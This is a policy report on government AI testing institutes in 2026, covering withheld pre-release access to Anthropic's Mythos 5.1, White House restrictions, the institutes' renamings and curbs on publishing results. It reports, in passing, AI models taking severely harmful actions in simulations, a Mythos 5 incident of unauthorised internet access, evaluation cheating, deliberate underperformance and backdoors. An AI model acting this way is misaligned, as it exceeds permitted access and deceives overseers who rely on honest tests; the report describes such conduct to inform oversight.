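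METR also tested the model that Anthropic released as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the results were consistent with its own view that the model remained much less capable than the company's human researchers and engineers. That finding concerned the model's capacity to speed up AI research, not its alignment.

Neither METR nor the institute can compel a company to hand over a model or its records. The institute has the advantage of public funding and links to the government's intelligence and cyber agencies. The institute is sharing the records of its July incident with METR for an independent review.

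### Work that remains inside the companies

Only frontier labs train frontier models, so they still do the most direct work on preventing misalignment. Outsiders can invent a method and try it on a small or open-weight model. The institute's researchers have retrained open models for their persuasion experiments, and in October 2026 the institute reported on whether excluding dangerous material from training data makes open biological models safer. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one, and only a frontier lab can train a model that large to find out.

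The labs also control the evidence about what causes their models' behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for convenient reasoning. To test this, they would need to know which tasks Anthropic used and what it rewarded, and they might also need to train versions of the model with different rewards. They recommend further work by researchers with detailed information about training, who for now are mostly the labs' own staff.

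Anthropic can also search for misconduct on a scale no institute can match. After its own incidents, it scanned its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million records this flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. Outsiders have to take much of that result on trust, and the search relied on one Anthropic model to recognise misconduct by others.

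Some of the risk now arises before a model reaches any outside tester, while a lab is still developing it or using it internally. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks are emerging during development. The institute proposes to work out better practices with the labs rather than impose requirements, so the labs will decide how much of their training outsiders can examine.

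## What happened when access was withheld?

### Missing access in 2024

Within months of its founding, the British institute was having trouble getting access to unreleased models. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the institute test their models before release, though Google DeepMind had given it some early access (*Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that companies could not satisfy a different tester in every country and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

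It was hard to show that any company had broken its commitment, because nobody had settled what Sunak's "early or priority access" meant. But access improved. Both institutes received models from Anthropic and OpenAI for the joint tests of late 2024, and the cooperation later deepened. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in September 2025 that it was giving government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with versions the public could not use and internal security information. The researchers also tried to bypass early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences partly because of what they found. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

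In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Fable is the generally available version of Anthropic's strongest model, and Mythos is a less restricted version for vetted users.

### How Washington began to control access

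By then the US government was limiting who could use these models. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations with access. The White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, and the model's ability to exploit software flaws was also a security concern.

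In early June President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the government early access to models for testing. Ten days later his administration issued a directive barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 inside or outside the United States. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because the directive was difficult to comply with. A member of the House of Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes. The administration cited national security and a weakness in the model's safeguards, which Anthropic disputed. Access was restored after weeks of negotiation.

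The administration took a softer approach to OpenAI. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

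In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government was now choosing who got the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to CNBC's report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse meant to help find and repair software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access. A White House official denied that the government approved releases and said "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

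Both accounts could be accurate. A company may be legally free to refuse a request and still expect trouble if it does. The companies had seen from the June directive how quickly the government could cut off their customers.

Gioino (2026) reported in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the White House met AI companies on 4 August to discuss a finished voluntary framework for testing models' cyber risks, while Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable governance. The administration declined to publish the framework. In September, organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not check whether it included anything about foreign testers.

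### The Mythos 5.1 omission

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before the release, although comparable American organisations had. According to The Next Web, the newspaper said this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with Politico's 2024 reporting, but this was the first known case since early access became routine.

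Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its launch announcement, the company said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others in the US and abroad. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the announcement and a Cabinet Office reply that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A government spokesperson also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

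The omission mattered because the British institute, which had discovered Mythos 5's misconduct in July, was well placed to check before the launch whether the successor, Mythos 5.1, behaved better. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

In simulations published on 23 October, the institute also found a large improvement. But for the first weeks after release, the public had only the developer's figures on this point.

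### The White House request and its reversal

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity policy office, had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

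A senior American official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official said this was appropriate "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request so far. What OpenAI did is less clear. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but said only that OpenAI might withhold its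 own.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American company Alphabet. According to The Straits Times, Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the reversal.

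### How long was the interruption?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. The 17 days run from Politico's report of the request to the Telegraph's report of its withdrawal, so they measure how long the request was in the news. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing more than three weeks before Politico's report.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September: Politico reports the request | 11 October: the Telegraph reports the reversal | 17 |
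| 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | 11 October: the Telegraph reports the reversal | 40 |
| 1 September: Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 | 23 October: the institute publishes results for the model | 52 |

For Mythos 5.1, 40 days is the better estimate, but it could be too high or too low. Testing before release would have begun in August, so the institute had already missed some time by 1 September. The end date is also uncertain, because the Telegraph reported that companies had permission to share models, which does not establish when Anthropic shared one. The institute must have had Mythos 5.1 some time before 23 October, since its researchers had tested it and written up the results by then.

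The interruption was shorter for OpenAI, if there was one. The institute had access to GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so any gap lasted less than six weeks, and the models it might have missed were Sol and Luna.

The Next Web suggested in September that the next launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI also had a new flagship model that month, GPT-6.2 Astra. Eight days after Anthropic's launch, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that British access had been restored but that the institute could no longer take it for granted. Their account is consistent with the institute having tested the November models before release, but does not establish that it did.

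### Was it a security precaution?

The official explanation is partly convincing. A model that is very good at finding software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and the US government had reason to want its own systems checked first. It had also restricted other foreign users. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. So the administration does not seem to have singled out Britain.

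The institute's July incident may have been another reason for caution. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, and on 1 October, ten days before the reported reversal, the institute announced that it could resume most of its own evaluations. This timing is consistent with a precaution that ended once the problem was fixed. But the American official did not mention the incident, and the policy as described would have applied regardless of how carefully the British ran their tests.

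The policy is also hard to reconcile with earlier events. The official said it covered every new frontier model, yet the institute had received GPT-6 Astra before release in the same week that it missed Mythos 5.1. OpenAI classes Astra as having a "critical" level of cyber ability, so it was hardly safer to share. The institute had also been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though a US government review had led to that model being limited to selected American organisations. Perhaps American agencies had finished reviewing those two models but not Mythos 5.1. If so, the policy determined the order of access, and the length of any British delay would depend on how quickly the Americans worked.

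A rule that makes the British institute wait for the US centre could be a serious weakness, since the US centre has far fewer technical staff. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute had more overall capacity. Waiting leaves the larger team less time to find faults before release.

*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy think tank Chatham House, doubts that such controls achieve much, because they do not slow the development of more capable models and restrictions do not entirely stop valuable technology from spreading. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that the labs' security would not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, withholding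 access from British testers for a few weeks would do little to keep the models from hostile countries. It might still give American agencies time to repair their systems, which was the purpose the official gave.

### Was it a bargaining move?

The timing looks suspicious. Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Burnham had pledged there to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to seek common international safety standards, while Trump had argued that American developers should largely police themselves. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston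 Byrne, a lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

These explain why Washington might have wanted leverage, but they are not evidence that it demanded anything. The Mythos 5.1 omission also came three weeks before the UN meeting, and the wider American controls began in the spring. The Telegraph reported that lobbying by a British minister helped end the restriction, but governments also lobby each other over ordinary administrative decisions.

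Britain did not appear to soften its position on AI oversight in return. On 12 October, the day after the reported reversal, Narayan told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. In the same statement (Narayan 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*), he announced that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and consider changes to a cybersecurity bill.

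The precaution explanation fits the US government's record better than the bargaining one, because it had imposed similar limits on many foreign and domestic users. But the precaution put American agencies first and gave the British no say. An official could have sincerely wanted to protect US systems and also been glad to remind an ally who controlled the models.

### Can oversight rest on goodwill?

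Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, took the Mythos 5.1 omission as proof that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. The British government had no penalty to impose, and it did not even criticise Anthropic in public. Its silence was prudent because it wanted access to the company's next model, but it did nothing to discourage refusal.

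Voluntary access had still let the institute test dozens of advanced systems, including some of Anthropic's most restricted models. One interruption of about six weeks does not outweigh that record. The evidence available in September did not justify McBride's claim that any British AI strategy relying on the institute for more than another two years was "unserious".

The greater difficulty is that Britain needed the consent of both Anthropic, which could decide not to share a model, and the US government, which could press Anthropic not to. For Mythos 5.1, outsiders still cannot tell how much of the decision came from each. Butcher writes that the White House order prompted Anthropic's restriction, but Politico did not report the request until more than three weeks after the launch, and nobody has published when it was made. Anthropic referred to coordinating with the government, which suggests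 that it was not acting entirely alone.

A British law could deal with an unwilling company, but the American government would still have power over American firms. A company that received a British demand for a model and an American order to withhold it would have to disobey one of them or perhaps leave the British market. So even if the labs are willing or the law requires them to cooperate, Britain also needs an understanding with Washington about when its testers can start work, preferably one that does not require a minister to lobby for each exception.

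Voluntary access works reasonably well for research, since an institute can often use another model or study the missing one later. But it works badly for oversight, because the institute most needs to see a model when a company or government has a reason to withhold it.

### What the institute could do without access

Even during the interruption, the institute could have tested Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer. According to Ticong, Fable 5.1 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1. Testers could have studied how Fable behaved on ordinary tasks and tried to break its safeguards, but they could not easily have measured its full hacking ability.

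The institute could also continue its persuasion experiments and its work on open-weight models. But those models trail closed ones by some months, so tests on them would come too late to warn anyone before a closed model's release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access by expanding its other work. Among other things, they propose that it support Britain's AI assurance industry, the private firms that check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. They say this industry employs 12,500 people. The institute could maintain Inspect as a common testing tool and help write the standards for systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing organisations, could then approve firms that met those standards. This would give the institute influence over how British organisations use AI, even without early access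 to the model.

They also want the institute to do more research on how to verify claims about AI systems, and on how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think it is well placed to act as an honest broker between countries because it belongs to neither the United States nor China. Its present role is security research, so ministers would have to widen its mandate before it could support the assurance industry.

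## What did the renamings toward security change?

The UK institute, the US centre and the international network of institutes changed their names four times in total between February 2025 and autumn 2026, and all three dropped the word "safety". Only the UK institute added the word "security". The US centre took a name about standards and innovation, then one about "super intelligence", and the network chose one about measurement.

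| Change | Added | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 14 February 2025 | Criminal misuse team, work with a defence laboratory, testing of models from any country | Bias and freedom of speech | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control |
| US centre, 3 June 2025 | Rival countries' AI, resistance to foreign regulation, American "dominance" of standards | Safety and human rights as stated aims | Voluntary agreements, testing, guidelines |
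| International network, December 2025 | Britain as coordinator | "Safety" and "institutes" in the name | All ten members, work on shared testing methods |
| US centre, autumn 2026 | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" | The six tasks of June 2025 |

### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle announced the British renaming days after a summit in Paris at which the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's tone was very similar.

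The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, starting with ways to stop people from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess risks from advanced models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

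The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of his department were dealing with these matters, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

Fortune reported that the institute had also explicitly given up work on AI-driven disinformation. The press release, Kyle's speech and his letter don't mention disinformation, and ten months later the institute's researchers published their largest study of political persuasion.

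The press release does not mention loss of control over AI either, but Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". He also said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. In his letter, he repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

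Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. However, in July 2026 the institute published results for several Chinese models.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. Both statements are broadly true of the tests for weapons and hacking skills, which the institute was already running in 2024, but less true of bias, which the founders had included in its work and Kyle removed.

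### The United States, March and June 2025

American officials began changing the institute's vocabulary before they changed its name. In early March 2025, NIST sent a revised research agreement to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations that worked with the institute. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, NIST told partner scientists to remove the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* says the terms were removed from the list of skills expected of members. It also quotes a new priority, "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

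The instruction showed partners which subjects the government no longer wanted to hear about, but it did not necessarily end any research, because scientists can study the same faults under another label. In 2026, "safety" was also removed from the consortium's own name. The consortium had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six groups working on measurement and evaluation.

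When the U.S. Department of Commerce presented the institute's strategic vision in May 2024, it described two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. It also wanted societies that "uphold human rights, safety, and trust" to write the rules for AI. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced the institute's new name on 3 June 2025, omits all of this.

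Lutnick gave the renamed centre six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- Compare American AI with that of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
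- Look for security weaknesses, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems.
- Coordinate testing with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office.
- Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments, and ensure American dominance of international standards.

The old institute had already planned guidelines, agreements and testing. The new tasks, which concerned rival countries and foreign regulation, gave the centre a role in trade policy as well as testing. It was also to be industry's main point of contact in the government, so the officials who look for faults in American companies' models must also defend those companies against foreign rules. The British institute has no comparable duty, although Kyle promised that its tests would not be a barrier to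 market access.

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that the centre would keep commercial AI secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and described the change as a move from safety to "secure innovation".

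### The international network, December 2025

In San Diego in early December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* does not mention crime, weapons or foreign threats. The government justified the network by arguing that shared testing methods would build public trust, which would encourage people to use AI.

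The American account of the same network gives it a different purpose. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's first joint product after the change, published in February 2026, was more modest than either stated purpose. It listed agreed practices and open questions on automated evaluations, in which software runs and scores the tests.

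"Measurement" may simply have been a word that ten governments with different politics could all accept, because they could agree on how to score a model without agreeing on which dangers matter most.

### "Super intelligence", autumn 2026

The third American name came from President Trump's campaign against the word "artificial". *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the campaign to July 2025, when Trump said he did not like anything artificial and called the technology "pure genius". He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his followers on several options on 19 September 2026, and announced "super intelligence" at the United Nations three days later.

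His order of 29 September told the executive branch to use the new term "to the maximum extent permitted by law" and not to acknowledge the old one. It also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc.

The order had little to do with security. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes it as part of an effort by politicians and technology executives to counter a public backlash against AI and data centres. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% the new term.

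The centre's tasks barely changed in 2026. NIST's page lists the same six as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the centre now works with "NIST staff", where Lutnick had named one of the agency's laboratories. The tasks did change in 2025, though an outsider judging by the centre's name would expect a much bigger change in 2026.

Congress may change the name again. June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST. This would add "security" to the American institute's name and, by fixing the name in law, make it harder for a president to change.

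### What the institutes worked on afterwards

Beaumont's review of 2025 gives an idea of how the British institute used its "clearer, more focused remit". He names 12 studies, test programmes or research themes with a clear subject, not counting software, grants, statistical methods and exercises for officials. The table groups them by type of risk.

| Kind of risk | Items | Share | What they cover |
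|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and attacks on AI systems | 5 | 42% | Cyber tests, chemical and biological tests, biosecurity safeguards, poisoned training data, attacks on AI agents |
| The model's own behaviour | 4 | 33% | Alignment tests, self-replication, deliberate underperformance, monitoring of written reasoning |
| Effects on people and society | 3 | 25% | Persuasion, social and emotional effects of AI, economic effects |

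More than half of the items fall outside misuse and attacks. The shares are not enough to tell whether security work grew, because they cover only the year of the renaming and a director picks items he is proud of. But they are evidence against the idea that the new name turned the institute into a branch of the police or the intelligence services.

Some of the security work also concerned ordinary faults in the companies' products. The institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse. An exercise with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents across sectors.

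Kyle announced only one new team, for criminal misuse, and no closures. The bias work he described elsewhere in the department was already under way. Lutnick's statement neither created nor closed a team at the US centre.

The centre's published tests changed more visibly. In the 12 months before 3 June 2025, its two main reports on named models covered American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the 12 months after, its three main reports covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

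This count covers only the tests the centre published, a small part of those it ran, so it doesn't show that the centre stopped examining American models. Axios had expected the centre to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, but found in May 2026 that it was still testing models.

### What the critics say is missing

One criticism is that a security mission leaves out harms that involve no criminal or hostile state, such as a model giving worse advice to some groups of people or helping an employer screen out good candidates. Kyle answered that scientists should not decide what counts as bias because "they are not politicians". That is a reasonable worry about a technical body, but testers can measure whether a model treats similar people differently without deciding what the law should do about it.

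The renamed British institute covers fraud and child sexual abuse, which mostly hurt private citizens. Kyle noted that reports of AI-generated abuse images had quadrupled in a year. The institute has also continued to study persuasion. The main loss is that the government team with early access to unreleased models no longer studies bias. That loss is smaller than if the institute had dropped a danger outsiders cannot test for, because researchers can still find much of the bias in products already on sale. A late discovery of bias also does less damage than a late discovery that a model can explain how to make a weapon.

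The US government went further. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias". Brookings, a Washington think tank, criticised the first instruction and thought the purchasing rule itself sounded like censorship from above.

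The American centre continued to measure political content. Its tests of DeepSeek and Moonshot models checked how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which is a form of bias. In effect, the administration replaced concern about unfair treatment with concern about foreign propaganda. Both deserve testing, and a public body that tests only for foreign propaganda has chosen its subject for political reasons.

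The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the British change on other grounds. It saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to advanced AI for defence and national security, just as large AI companies were entering that market. It also argued that these AI models carry security risks of their own because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

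Kyle's texts only partly support this reading. He asked the defence laboratory to help assess whether models' scientific abilities could serve military as well as peaceful purposes, which is a question about risk, and did not ask it to find uses for the models. But the government announced its agreement with Anthropic on public services the same day, which did little to show that testing was separate from buying. AI Now's argument about vulnerability is more useful for the institute. If a model is easy to hijack, an army or police force that depends on it has a security problem, and a security institute ought to be among the first to look for it.

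### Political protection and secret knowledge

Defenders of the new names argue that renaming the institutes kept them alive. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the American change a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and said it reflected bipartisan support.

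It is hard to credit the new name with saving the centre, because the most serious threat, the planned dismissals at NIST, came in February 2025, and the centre had escaped the worst of it before Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the change in June. Fortune noted that Lutnick had also praised NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing. He may have already valued the scientists and chosen the new name to make them acceptable to the rest of the administration, but that is a guess. The new name did not bring the centre a bigger budget or a settled director.

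The protection may have mattered more for access than for money. In February 2025 a former senior Commerce official told Axios (2025) that being "allergic" to the word safety might have no short-term effect, and worried more about losing sight of the most powerful models. The new arrangement did fairly well on access, since the centre had agreements with five American developers by May 2026. Dropping the word was worthwhile if the centre needed to do so to get those agreements.

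The British institute was in less danger at home. Any protection it needed was from an American government hostile to talk of safety. American companies supplied most of the models it tested, and adding "security" to its name did not stop the White House from asking those companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute.

A second defence is that a security mission gives an institute access to secret knowledge that no company has. A tester may need to know how a weapon is built to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous or merely alarming. Britain's institute can draw on the defence laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the rest of the national security community. Such access was already part of the case for a public institute in 2023, so the renaming strengthened an existing advantage.

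In the United States the benefit is less direct because Lutnick put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations only, and it coordinates with other agencies on classified matters. The June 2026 executive order also called for classified benchmarks, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The centre can contribute its skill in designing tests, but its partners still hold the most sensitive knowledge.

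### Does a security mission favour misuse over misalignment?

Security officials usually begin with an attacker who has a goal and a target. This approach suits misuse better than misalignment, where there may be no attacker.

The American instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" adds to this difficulty. Testers can show that a model writes a working exploit by running the exploit. But they can only look for early signs that a model might escape control, and a sceptical official can dismiss those as speculation. Lutnick's list includes backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior", which an alignment researcher would also want to find, but it covers only adversaries' systems, even though an American model could hide bad behaviour too.

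The mandate still leaves room to study misconduct by the models themselves. Lutnick's introduction refers to vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the centre's research blog has a post on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. The July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 also demonstrated such misconduct, so it is now a demonstrable risk even on a narrow reading of the mandate.

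The centre's latest guidance, however, concerns "uplift", which usually means the extra help a model gives a person, such as someone trying to make a weapon. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, asks for comments by 22 February on a draft. The subject fits a security mission that starts with human attackers.

Britain's experience shows that an institute with a security mission can still work on alignment. Under its new name, the institute started its alignment grant fund, tested models for sabotage and investigated Mythos 5. The July incident began in a hacking test, so work on misuse led the institute to misalignment it might otherwise have missed. It could follow up because it employed alignment researchers and because Kyle had counted danger from the models themselves as a security matter. Lutnick's statement contained no instruction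 for the American centre to treat that danger the same way.

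## Can the institutes publish what they find, and whom do they answer to?

An institute's findings help people outside government only if the institute publishes them. Developers can discourage publication because they supply the models, and ministers and White House officials can prevent it because they are in charge of the institutes.

### What a reader can check

The published parts of governments' agreements with the labs do not settle whether a developer may review, delay or change a report. In the joint tests of 2024, the institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before publishing them. The British institute and Anthropic also shared findings on Mythos 5 while both were still working on their reports. Sharing results early lets a developer correct a mistake or repair a weakness before attackers read about it. But readers cannot tell whether the developer also persuaded the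 testers to soften their wording. The institutes could remove much of this doubt by publishing their rules for company review.

The British institute left out the models' names when it published its first results in May 2024. The results showed roughly what leading models could do, but readers could not repeat a test or compare a score with a developer's claims. The institute's trends report of December 2025 had the same weakness. Anonymity may have helped persuade rival companies to take part.

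Anonymising results no longer seems necessary. AISI published named results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic went on to share Fable before its release. The Mythos results largely supported the company, so they were only a mild test of its tolerance for being named. In July AISI also named the two open-weight models in its cyber comparison. Outsiders can download and test those models, but they can usually test only the public version of a closed model, with its safeguards on.

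The public is least able to check a finding when an institute shares it only with the developer and other parts of government, as the British institute mostly did at first. If the company later announces an improvement, the public has to take the company's word for what was wrong and whether it was fixed.

Developers publish some of the institutes' findings in their own system cards. In July 2026 Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute, and none found by the US centre. A company that publishes such findings deserves some credit, and doing so shows that it accepts them, but it still decides what to include. OpenAI's card for o1, for example, mentioned the government tests without giving their results. The lack of American findings is also hard to interpret, because the US centre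 may have found nothing new or may have reported privately.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by AI companies or by vendors those companies choose. This overlooks the government tests, but it is close to the truth for models that no institute has reported on. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on the companies they judge.

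### The order to stop publishing

In the United States, the White House has restricted publication more than any company is known to have done. The restrictions began after the centre announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing. According to Hadas Gold's August CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the centre deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, because it would conflict with an executive order President Trump planned to sign. The White House also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

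Trump signed the order on 2 June. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The US centre was not among them. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said CISA was in poor shape for the work and noted that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third.

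A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the newspaper's account. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to go on testing and to share its results inside government. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

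The pause was partial. The centre published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute on 23 July. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives average scores for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In early December, NIST's list of AI news showed no later assessment of any model, though the centre was still issuing guidance, including advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which ABC News carried in November, was therefore true of test results but not of all the centre's work.

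The exceptions suggest that officials thought it less risky, or more advantageous, to publish the faults of Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had directed the centre to do.

### Questions from Congress

A Republican senator raised the halt in June, before the August date that the Associated Press gives for Congress's questions about it. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems. He also wanted the NSA involved for its cybersecurity expertise.

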